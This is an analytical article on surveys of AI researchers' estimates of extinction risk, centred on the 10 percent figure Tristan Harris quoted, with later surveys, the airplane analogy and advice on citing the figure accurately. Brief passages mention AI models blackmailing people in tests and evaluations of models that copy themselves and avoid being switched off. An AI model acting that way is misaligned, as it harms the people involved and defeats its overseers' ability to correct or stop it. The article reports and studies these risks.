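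The tournament tested whether experts could convince outsiders. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups had four months to argue and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. Some exchanges went badly. Karger recalled that when one person cited a philosopher's estimate, a superforecaster objected that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence.

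The superforecasters may have been wrong. They earned their records on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. But one might expect specialists with a close understanding of a danger to persuade at least some intelligent listeners in four months.

Better discussion doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement. Karger's 22 participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, yet their estimates hardly converged. His team also looked for events before 2030 that would bring them closer together, but the best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of a 25-point gap. Karger suspects that the disagreement comes from deeper beliefs, such as how fragile the world is and whether regulators usually do their job. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for one kind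 of disaster tended to give higher estimates for others. Part of a 10 percent answer may therefore reflect a person's general outlook more than what they know about AI.

Grace concedes much of this in the AI Impacts FAQ. She writes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent, and that they vary so widely that individual answers must be fairly inaccurate on average. She would rather people respond to the numbers with urgent, more careful analysis than act on the exact figures.

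She still thinks the public should hear them, because the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, which would be very reassuring if it were true. This argument is the strongest reason for quoting the survey, because it holds even if the researchers are poor forecasters, as long as they are honest about what they think.

Grace's other reason is that policy always involves guesses about the future. A government that leaves a technology alone is betting that it is fairly safe, whether or not anyone writes down a probability. Grace prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Averaging their guesses cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors they share, for example because they grew up with the same films or work in a field that overestimates what it can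 build.

Karger makes a similar case for collecting such numbers, and compares them to the surveys in which economists have forecast inflation since the 1960s. The comparison works better for tracking changes in opinion than for estimating the level of risk, because economists find out within a year or so how wrong their forecasts were, while nobody will be able to check the answers to the control question that way.

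### The airplane

When Raskin asked Lester Holt on NBC to imagine boarding the plane that half its engineers distrusted, Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!"

Holt's answer was sensible whether or not the engineers were right. A passenger doesn't need to think a crash is likely, or wait until most of the engineers agree, to refuse to board. Risk analysts calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability of an event by the average loss if it happens, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes as E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]. If the loss is large enough, a fairly small probability is reason enough to stay off the plane.

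If the worried half of the engineers all said exactly 10 percent and the other half said zero, a passenger who trusted everyone equally would estimate a 5 percent chance of a fatal crash. Fewer than one commercial flight in a million ends in one, so this flight would be more than 50,000 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. The critics' doubts about who answered the survey make little difference. Even if only a fifth of the engineers were worried, the average would be 2 percent, and Holt would still be right not to board.

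The comparison is much more vulnerable to Karger's experiment. If the engineers' 10 percent were too high by a factor of 600,000, as the public's figure for AI was, the real estimate would be about 1 in 6 million, roughly the crash risk of an ordinary flight. Nobody has shown that AI researchers inflate their numbers this way, and Grace gives good reasons to doubt it. But listeners have no reason to consider the possibility, because they assume that aircraft engineers know what 10 percent means.

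The talk compares the researchers to engineers judging an existing plane. Aircraft engineers have drawings, measurements of how parts wear out, test flights, and records of thousands of earlier planes. If one of them says 10 percent, a colleague can ask which part will fail. In the summer of 2022, the survey's respondents were judging unspecified future systems that most of them would have no part in building. They had no statistics on past disasters and no agreed account of how this one would happen. Their 10 percent was a personal judgment, but the comparison makes it sound like the result of an inspection.

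Harris's version also suggests more agreement among the engineers than there was among the researchers. He says half of the engineers gave 10 percent, and he doesn't tell the audience what the other half answered. In the 2023 survey, answers to the general extinction question ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper that compares researchers' answers with those of AI models.

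If the plane's engineers answered as the researchers did on the long-run outcome question, 25 out of every 100 would say that it can't crash, 27 would give a crash a chance above zero but below 10 percent, and 48 would say 10 percent or more, some of them much more. A passenger could reasonably conclude that the engineers don't understand their own plane, which is an excellent reason not to board, and also that their estimates deserve little weight. The version of the analogy with a single 10 percent figure suggests neither conclusion.

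The comparison also leaves out the reasons for flying. On average, respondents to the long-run outcome question gave good outcomes more probability than bad ones, so many of them expected the destination to be worth reaching. A traveller can also take another flight or stay at home, whereas nobody can avoid living in a world with advanced AI by refusing to use it. This difference strengthens Harris's case, because people who never agreed to the trip would share the risk.

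In his May 2023 fact-check, Sundin replied that no such plane existed. This was a fair point about evidence, because nobody could inspect the AI that the survey asked about or give it a reliable failure rate. It was a weaker point about what to do. If half the engineers objected to a plane while it was still being designed, the airline would have good reason to listen, because changing a design is cheaper than repairing a fleet.

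His reply also fits less well now. By 2026, companies were running AI systems that could carry out long technical tasks with little supervision, and outside evaluators were testing them for dangerous abilities. The complete plane still doesn't exist, because no company has a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people, but large parts of it do, and engineers can examine them. Karger's sceptics had said they would raise their estimate for 2100 from 0.1 to 1 percent if independent evaluators concluded that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They gave such a finding about a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030.

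The 2022 survey's respondents were still guessing about machines they had not seen. The survey closed in August of that year, almost four months before ChatGPT came out.

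## Comparing the figure with later surveys

Only 162 people answered the question behind Harris's statistic, so a larger survey could easily have contradicted it. AI Impacts ran a larger one in October 2023, seven months after the talk, and the result supported Harris's "half", with 51 percent of the 661 people who answered the control question giving a probability of 10 percent or more.

The figure held up only for that question, however. When AI Impacts worded the question differently in the same survey, the share fell to as low as 38 percent. In 2019, another team had found a median probability of 2 percent for an "extremely bad" outcome. In several other surveys cited in this debate, respondents weren't asked for a probability, so the results can neither confirm nor refute the 10 percent claim.

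### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS, ICML, three other conferences or a journal, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, responded. Almost all the questions matched those of 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Each respondent got the long-run outcome question and one of three extinction questions, one of which was the new question with a 100-year limit.

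| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome question, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General extinction question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control question | 661 | 10% | Shown only as a bar in a chart | 51% |
| General extinction question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | Shown only as a bar in a chart | 41% |

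The 16.2 percent comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put a slightly altered version of the general extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. People who come to hear about AI risk are a very different group from conference authors.

Grace and colleagues describe the last column in their abstract as people who gave "at least" a 10 percent chance, but in their results section they write "greater than 10%". The abstract must be right, because if 51 percent had answered the control question with more than 10 percent, the median would also have been more than 10 percent.

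This time, about 337 people gave the answer Harris cited, up from 81, and the margin of error due to chance fell from 8 percentage points to 4. By the method in Sundin's fact-check, the control question's response rate would be about 3.3 percent, lower than in 2022, so the survey would count as worse even though it collected four times as many answers.

The larger groups in the later survey also help to explain why the control question had a higher median than the broader general question in 2022. The medians were again 10 and 5 percent, but the shares of respondents who answered 10 percent or more were close, at 51 and 47 percent. Two groups of this size with identical views would differ by four points or more about one time in ten. The wording probably raises the answers a little, but the medians make the effect look much bigger than it is.

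The 100-year limit had the opposite effect. The median stayed the same, but the share answering 10 percent or more fell from 47 to 41 percent. A drop that large is hard to attribute to chance, so some researchers had evidently been including disasters more than a century away.

The long-run outcome question got the lowest answers of the four, which is awkward for anyone quoting these numbers, because its wording should have pushed the answers up. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. A likely reason for the low answers is that respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, so any points they gave to "extremely bad" had to come from the other four. Someone asked only about extinction can answer 10 percent without thinking about the other 90.

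Answers to this question also changed the most between the surveys. The share giving at least 10 percent to an extremely bad outcome dropped from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean from 14 to 9 percent. Lester Holt's sentence on NBC, the most faithful to the 2022 results, would have been wrong by the end of 2023, because 38 percent isn't "nearly half". Harris's sentence, which critics attacked much more, would still have been right about the numbers.

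It isn't clear why the answers fell. The four added venues don't seem to explain it, since respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions. Researchers also moved their forecast for HLMI from 2060 to 2047, so a belief that powerful AI was further off doesn't explain the fall either. The $50 payments may have brought in people with less interest in the subject, and far fewer people dropped out partway. If either of these explains the fall, the 2022 survey somewhat overstated researchers' worry. The control question might not have revealed this, because its 2022 result was so imprecise that a fall from 57 to 51 percent could have gone unnoticed.

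The 2023 survey also wasn't a fully independent check. By October, respondents had seen a year of publicity about AI risk, including two widely signed open letters and the talk itself. Some had probably heard that half of AI researchers gave a 10 percent chance of extinction, and could have taken 10 percent as the normal answer. The fall on the long-run outcome question suggests that any such effect was small.

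In 2023, 68 percent of the same researchers thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad one. Fifty-five percent told AI Impacts that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. The researchers were split on slowing down, the speakers' main request. Thirty-five percent said slower progress over five years would make them most optimistic, while 39 percent chose faster progress.

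Respondents agreed far more about false information than about extinction. About 86 percent thought that AI's ability to spread it, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Harris and Raskin had spent much longer on cloned voices than on extinction, and this would have been a stronger statistic for that argument, but it didn't exist yet in March 2023.

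### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time. That can't be right, because AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports a mean answer of 18.3 percent and a median of 10 percent for the general extinction question in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). For all three extinction questions together, with 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2 percent. About 51 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, and 26 percent answered 25 percent or more. The Czech site SMARTmania gives the same median and a rounded mean in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, but presents them as results for the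 1,489 answers. Neither article gives a separate result for the control question.

Across the three questions in the 2023 survey, about 47 percent of respondents put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. That share had risen by only four or five points in a year, but the rise was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent. It is therefore true that the median doubled, but this describes the change badly. The comparison assumes that AI Impacts divided respondents among the three questions in the same proportions both times.

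With this change, the 10 percent figure in the *New York Times* essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin would match the 2024 result for the general extinction question, which the essay's wording resembled.

The newer survey is weaker in some respects. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, against 17 percent in 2022. It then removed 472 replies, nearly a quarter, because they came from people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the organisers also warned that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Harris's airplane comparison fits less well if the survey includes fewer of the people who build the technology.

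The answers varied widely. A quarter of respondents gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more, according to a chart that the writer Richard Hanania describes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". That is fair about the size of the risk, but 72 percent of respondents agreed that society should give AI safety research more priority.

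### Surveys by other groups

AI Impacts has asked the long-run outcome question repeatedly since 2016, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This consistency is less impressive because another team got a lower figure. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Of the 2,652 they contacted, 524 took part, or about 20 percent. Grace and colleagues report that the median for an extremely bad outcome in that survey was 2 percent.

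The median was 2 percent, so at least half of the answers were 2 percent or lower. Since many people like to answer 5, the share at 10 percent or more was probably well below half. The year of the survey doesn't explain the difference very well, because AI Impacts had found 5 percent three years earlier. Zhang's result is the best evidence that a different team, asking much the same people, could have found less worry. But she and her colleagues did not ask about a failure of control, as the question Harris quoted did.

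Karger and his colleagues used a much stricter question in their 2022 forecasting tournament. They asked how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100, which excluded disempowerment and set a deadline. The median answer was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. There were so few AI experts that their true median could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.5 to 10 percent. The organisers had also recruited them as specialists for a tournament about threats to humanity, so one might expect them to be more worried than the average conference author. Their low median fits Grace's suspicion that literal extinction accounts for only part of the answers to her questions, though the deadline will also have lowered the median.

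Critics of the 10 percent claim can cite a larger survey of some 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in 2024 by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London. Portfolio reports that only 3 percent of respondents in a study of over 4,000 researchers, evidently this one, named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. This result is compatible with the figure Harris cited, because a researcher can think that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity's control over its future and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

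In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace criticises the London survey's response rate, which she puts at 4 percent. She also objects that the team chose whom to invite in a way outsiders can't check, excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys, and doesn't seem to report any attempt to measure non-response bias. She runs a competing survey, so this is one side's account. The London survey asked about people's main concern, so even a perfect sample wouldn't provide an estimate of probability.

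*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a small study, but it is more useful for understanding the reasons for the disagreement. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, with some doctoral students and AI safety researchers, and 111 replied. Field describes two clusters of beliefs. People in one see AI as a tool that humans can control, and tend to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation.

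Field asked for agreement on a five-point scale rather than probabilities, so his results can't be compared with the 10 percent figure. They suggest why the control question divides researchers so evenly. Someone who believes an AI could be switched off, as 35 percent of his respondents did, has good reason to answer close to zero. But 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who also thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

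He found that the least worried people knew least about the ideas of AI safety, and he recommends explaining those ideas better. But their lack of worry could also explain their lack of knowledge, since people who find a danger implausible seldom read about it. He also overstates respondents' ignorance in his abstract, where he writes that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that very different AI systems would pursue the same sub-goals. In his table, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 37 percent who knew at least something about it.

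Two other results often get mixed up with the 10 percent claim. The 36 percent in BroBible's article, which warned of a "nuclear-level catastrophe", matches a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. In that survey, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree without believing that the chance was as high as 10 percent or that the catastrophe would cause extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion.

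The news site Cybernews came closer to Harris's question in October 2026, when it surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* With so few respondents, the result could be off by about ten points either way through chance alone. "Catastrophe" is also, again, a looser word than extinction.

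### The surveys side by side

| Survey | People invited | Response rate | Question | Result | Comparable with the 10 percent claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two venues | Somewhat above 15% | Long-run outcome | Median 5% | Partly: broader outcome |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 20% | Similar to long-run outcome | Median 2% | Partly: broader outcome |
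| AI Impacts, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 17% | Control question | Median 10% | Source of the claim |
| Karger's tournament, 2022 | Recruited experts and superforecasters | Does not apply | Extinction by AI before 2100 | Medians 3% (AI experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters) | Partly: stricter outcome, with a date |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | Authors at conferences in the field | 5% | Is a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible? | 36% agreed | No |
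| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 15% | Long-run outcome and three extinction questions | Medians 5% or 10%; 38 to 51% gave 10% or more | Yes, for the control question |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 10% | Three extinction questions combined | 51% gave 10% or more | Mostly |
| University College London, 2024 | AI researchers chosen by the team | 4%, according to Grace | Main concern, in their own words | 3% named existential risk | No |
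| Field, 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 10% | Agreement with nine statements | 77% said researchers should be concerned | No |
| Cybernews, 2026 | Authors of AI papers | Not given | AI catastrophe this century | Over 40% gave 10% or more | Partly: looser outcome |

The most consistent finding across three consecutive AI Impacts surveys is that a large share of the researchers who answered, from well over a third to about half, gave a disaster on the scale of extinction at least a 10 percent chance. This was true before and after ChatGPT, with and without a time limit on the prediction, and whether AI Impacts invited authors from two venues or six. These results are evidence against the claim that only a fringe of the field thinks this way.

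The "half" in the statistic is less secure. It is accurate for the control question in 2022 and 2023, and for the three extinction questions combined in 2024. For the other questions in 2023, it would have been three to twelve percentage points too high. Someone who wanted a lower number could choose the long-run outcome question, answered by the same researchers in the same month, as easily as Harris could choose the control question.

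The word "extinction" is the least supported part of the statistic. AI Impacts has never asked conference authors about extinction separately from disempowerment, so none of its percentages measures the risk of extinction alone, which is what Harris's audience heard about. The tournament did ask about extinction separately, and its AI experts put the probability at 3 percent.

AI Impacts also produced all the results that closely match the claim. Repeating a survey shows that its result wasn't a fluke, but any bias from the organisers' wording, reputation or choice of venues will recur. A survey in which an unconnected team repeated the control question word for word and asked separately about extinction alone would be more informative than another round from AI Impacts.

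## Citing such a survey accurately in a public warning

Harris made the 10 percent claim in about 20 words. An accurate version takes about 30, because it has to include the number of people who answered and say that the outcome included disempowerment. A speaker can add the lower median from the general extinction question in another 25 words. At 150 words a minute, the full version would have lengthened an hour-long talk by about 14 seconds.

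Some of the critics also needed a few more words to describe the survey accurately. In interviews in 2025 and 2026, Harris quoted individual insiders at AI companies. Their views are quicker to state than a survey result, but they show much less about what researchers in general believe.

### Five details to include

A short, accurate version of the claim would cover five things:

1. The survey and its year. Anyone can look up "AI Impacts, 2022", and the date tells them that the answers came before ChatGPT. "A recent survey", the phrase that both NBC and Tegmark used, was fair in spring 2023 but goes stale as people keep sharing the video or article.
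2. The people asked. AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences. "AI researchers" will do as a short form, but "all AI researchers" won't.
3. The number who answered the question quoted. This is 162, and not the 738 who answered at least part of the survey.
4. The outcome, in the words of the question or close to them. This includes the cause, human inability to control AI, and would include a deadline if the question had one.
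5. The result of the sister question, the one that differs least from the question quoted. For the control question this is the general extinction question, which had a median of 5 percent.

The response rate isn't on the list because it takes too long to explain. An audience that hears "4 percent" will assume the other 96 percent saw the question and ignored it. The number of answers is harder to misunderstand.

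If space is short, the number of answers and the outcome should stay, because the claim changes without them. The survey's name mainly helps people check the claim, so it can go in small print or under the video.

A caveat should be in the same sentence as the number, because people repeat single sentences from a talk. Harris told his San Francisco audience that he wasn't attributing minds to AI models, but he said so separately, and Senator Murphy left that caveat out of his tweet about chemistry.

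### The claim at three lengths

A slide has room for the first four details:

> Of 162 machine-learning researchers who answered a question from AI Impacts in 2022, half saw at least a 10% chance that failure to control AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

This slide omits that most of the people AI Impacts invited never replied, and that a similar question produced a median half as high. It also doesn't mention that the question behind the figure had no deadline, so some readers will assume the figure refers to the next few decades. But it does give the number of people, 162, so readers can see that the group is small.

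A speaker can fit in the fifth detail:

> In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers. Half of the 162 who answered one question saw at least a 10 percent chance that we'll fail to control AI and end up extinct or permanently powerless. A second group was asked the question without the part about control, and their median answer was 5 percent.

That sentence is long to say aloud, and most speakers would want to split it in two. "Permanently powerless" is easier to say than the survey's phrase but a little less exact. The sentence still doesn't mention that the survey set no deadline or that some people didn't reply. It may also puzzle attentive listeners, because the broader question got the lower answer. That is probably due to chance, but explaining it would take another sentence.

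An article has room for a paragraph:

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts invited about 4,271 authors from two machine-learning conferences to take a survey, and 17 percent answered at least part of it. The survey team asked some of them how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of the 162 who answered said 10 percent or more. Another 149 answered the same question without the condition about control, and their median answer was 5 percent. Neither question set a time frame or separated extinction from disempowerment. On average, respondents thought AI was more likely to have good long-run outcomes than bad ones. The answers are personal judgments rather than measurements of the risk, and researchers who didn't reply may hold different views.

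Reading this aloud takes about 50 seconds, roughly as long as Harris spent on the statistic and the plane at the start of the talk. It still omits how widely the answers varied, how many people dropped out partway, and who funded the survey. A writer today should add that AI Impacts got a similar result when it repeated the control question in October 2023, after the talk.

### The case for brevity

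A warning does no good if people stop listening halfway through. On *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, Lester Holt said "Leave me at the gate!" in reaction to a comparison that took Raskin a few seconds, and it's hard to imagine the paragraph getting the same response. Brevity also makes sense when a missed warning would do far more harm than a false one. Harris could reasonably expect curious viewers to look up the survey, which the Center listed first among its sources under the video.

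These are good reasons to leave out the response rate, the drop-outs and most of the paragraph. They justify what Harris omitted less well, because he stated the figure twice in a row and could have added the missing words the second time.

Citing the survey accurately would also have barely weakened his argument. Someone who refuses to board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing would also refuse at 5 percent, and few people would be reassured to hear that they might survive but permanently lose control of their future.

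### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Speakers may leave out caveats for fear that audiences will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and colleagues (2020) tested whether caveats have this effect in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a topic such as immigration or global warming, either alone or with a numerical range or a statement in words that it was uncertain.

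People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This suggests that a speaker should state uncertainty in numbers and avoid vague phrases such as "according to a disputed survey".

Quoting the margin of 42 to 58 percent would have made the survey sound more exact than it was, because that range accounts only for chance.

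The experiments also differ from Harris's situation because participants read about facts that someone could in principle measure, whereas he was campaigning and quoting guesses about an unprecedented event. Telling people that experts disagree may do more damage than giving them a range. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) found that messages about scientists disagreeing often had negative effects on audiences, while error ranges and probabilities generally did not.

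By that finding, a speaker can fairly safely qualify the "half" and the 10 percent. It would be riskier to tell an audience that a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance. But hiding that disagreement is also risky, because a critic may reveal it later.

### Picking one question from several

Of the three questions, Harris quoted the one with the highest median. In his fact-check, Mathias Sundin chose a more optimistic result, correctly pointing out that respondents gave a higher probability to extremely good outcomes than to extremely bad ones. On the long-run outcome question, the means were 24 and 14 percent.

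Sundin's point corrects the impression that AI researchers as a group dread their own work, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller. If a drug transformed the lives of 24 patients in 100 and killed 14, few doctors would prescribe it to healthy people. An audience needs both numbers, particularly if someone is asking it to support slowing AI down.

Picking the most striking of several results also tends to exaggerate, even if every result is genuine. Suppose AI Impacts had put three questions to separate groups of 150 researchers, and exactly half of all researchers would have answered 10 percent or more to each. Chance would typically move the share in each group by about 4 percentage points. The highest of the three shares would, on average, be about 3.5 points too high, at 53 or 54 percent, and a shift of that size can be enough to double the median.

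The best protection against cherry-picking is to choose the survey question before looking at the answers. A speaker warning about machines escaping human control should quote the question about loss of control, whatever its result. Most of "The A.I. Dilemma" was about what companies and criminals might do with AI, so the general extinction question would have suited it better. That question covers disasters that people cause with AI as well as failures of control.

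Someone who has already seen all the results can at least quote shares instead of medians. In 2022, the statement "about half said 10 percent or more" was true of both the control question and the long-run outcome question, even though one median was twice the other.

### The critics' versions

The Daily Beast complained that only 3 percent of the experts AI Impacts contacted, and 20 percent of the respondents, "answered the question at all". AI Impacts had shown it to only some of the respondents, but readers will conclude that nearly everyone who saw the question avoided it.

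The complaint, like Harris's own claim, can be made accurate with only a few more words. An accurate version that is still embarrassing for Harris is "Only 162 people answered the question Harris quoted, and most of the researchers AI Impacts invited never took the survey."

Upcarta's title for Sundin's fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, is wrong in a different way. The "No" would be justified if someone had shown that the true share was well below half, but the critics had shown only that the survey was weak evidence for the 50% figure. A correct headline would have been "We don't know what half of AI researchers believe."

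Scientific American made a similar mistake when it headlined an article about the 2023 survey *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A survey can exaggerate how worried researchers are, but one would have to know how large the risks are to know that it exaggerates them.

### Kara Swisher's question

According to The Daily Beast, the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris, telling him that the figure came from "a non-peer reviewed survey, a single question one, with around 150 responses". Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey."

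Swisher was right at the time about peer review and close on the number of responses. The survey had many questions, though, and the 10 percent claim rested on just one of them. The Daily Beast quotes only those four words of Harris's reply, so it is hard to tell whether he was conceding her point or about to name other evidence. His reply was sound advice, but he had not given it to the audience in San Francisco.

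The dates don't support The Daily Beast's account of the exchange, which suggests hypocrisy by saying that Harris co-wrote the *New York Times* essay based on the same survey "weeks later." The *Times* published the essay on 24 March 2023. The description of Swisher's podcast episode, Vox Media's *A.I. Doomsday with Tristan Harris*, mentions that she and her co-host first discussed Sam Altman's Senate testimony, which he gave on 16 May, and a fake image of the Pentagon in flames, which spread on 22 May.

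The Center for Humane Technology rebroadcast the interview on 2 June and said in *Feed Drop* (2023) that Harris had "recently" sat down with Swisher. So the original episode must have come out between 22 May and 2 June, about two months after the essay.

The Daily Beast doesn't name the podcast and refers only to a "post-presentation interview", so Swisher could have asked her question on an earlier occasion. But the article's order of events is impossible, because it misdates the New York presentation to April and puts the essay even later. If the exchange took place on the podcast, Harris had already published the essay, so he wasn't ignoring his own advice when he wrote it. He can still be faulted for relying on one survey in the essay without warning readers how few people had answered the relevant question.

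### From the survey to insiders' estimates

Insiders were part of the argument from the start, because people at AI companies had prompted Harris and Raskin to prepare the talk. In two later interviews, Harris quoted insiders on the chance of catastrophe.

The first was on *The Diary of a CEO* in November 2025. In The Singju Post's transcript, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), Harris tells a story about a co-founder of a powerful AI company. Someone asked the co-founder to imagine a 20 percent chance that everybody dies and an 80 percent chance of utopia, and he said he would "clearly accelerate". The host, Steven Bartlett, replied that a friend had told him almost the same thing about a founder.

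If the story is true, it reveals a frightening attitude to risk. But Harris appears to have heard it second-hand, and he doesn't name the co-founder. The 20 percent was also part of a hypothetical choice, so the co-founder may have thought the real risk was higher or lower. Bartlett's story adds little confirmation, because he and Harris may have heard about the same conversation.

In the April 2026 Making Sense interview, the host, Sam Harris, asked what probability someone like Altman would give that AI destroys everything. Tristan Harris answered, "between 10 and 20%". He also said he had heard that 20 percent of Anthropic's staff would vote to pause AI development immediately, and asked listeners to consider what the others believed. The staff figure wasn't a poll result, as he introduced it as what people would say "if you were to poll" them.

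Such remarks can easily turn into statistics. The summary website Shortform, for example, claims on its Making Sense page that internal polling at companies like Anthropic shows up to 20 percent of technical staff seeing a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction. The writer combined two separate figures, changed a question about pausing into one about extinction, and presented a rumour as a poll result. There is no known poll against which readers can check this claim, whereas they can check Harris's 2022 statistic against the published survey.

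Harris also relied increasingly on things AI systems had done. When asked about AI's dangers on The Great Simplification in March 2026, he listed job losses, surveillance, misuse and loss of control, and mentioned AI models that had blackmailed people in tests. He gave no probability for these dangers. A month later, on Making Sense, he said that two years earlier many of the risks could have been called hypothetical, but that "we have evidence now".

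Such incidents make some of the survey's vague scenarios more concrete, and other researchers can examine them, but they don't give a probability of extinction. When a model blackmails a fictional executive in a test, it shows that this kind of failure is possible. People still have to judge how often it would happen outside the test and whether anyone would stop it.

Personal estimates also dominated the public debate of September 2026. It began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That article and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* also collected other people's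 estimates:

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI | Not given |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "Doom" | Not given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not given |
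| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Less likely than "a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | Not given |

These numbers are not all estimates of the same thing, even though several appear to agree with the 2022 median. Axios explains that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Axios adds that in AI laboratories, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

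Hubinger's estimate is better evidence than the survey in some respects. He specified extinction and gave a deadline, he works on the problem full time, and people can ask him for his reasons. He also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under human control. It would be odd for a company to advertise that, which counts against some readers' suspicion that the estimate was fear marketing. They were suspicious because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

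A list of famous people can't show how common their opinions are. If only one in 20 of the 4,271 researchers invited in 2022 had seen a 10 percent risk, journalists could still have found more than 200 of them to quote. AI Impacts invited researchers at random and also heard from people who weren't worried. Even a survey with a low response rate is better evidence for a claim about half of AI researchers than a collection of interviews.

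The two kinds of evidence suit different versions of the airplane comparison. Harris used the survey to describe passengers about to board a plane that half the engineers distrusted. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety saying that the company's next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. This matches Hubinger's position quite well, since he is a senior safety researcher discussing systems his industry hasn't built yet. Unlike Harris's version, it doesn't include the other engineers' views.

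On Making Sense, Tristan Harris said that the accepted risk of a nuclear meltdown is about one in a million per reactor per year, and contrasted this with insiders' estimates of 10 to 20 percent for AI. The reactor figure is an annual risk and the AI estimates have no deadline, so they aren't directly comparable. Hubinger did give a deadline, so his estimate can be converted to an annual risk. If the risk were the same each year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would be about 1 percent a year, or 10,000 times the accepted reactor risk. Over a century, a 10 percent chance would still be about 1,000 times that risk each year.

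The contrast therefore survives the correction, if the estimates are anywhere near right, though they rest on personal judgment and not on engineering data.

Sam Harris then remarked that "no one's saying 1 in a million". That may be true of the company heads he had in mind, but a quarter of the researchers who answered the long-run outcome question in 2022 had said zero.
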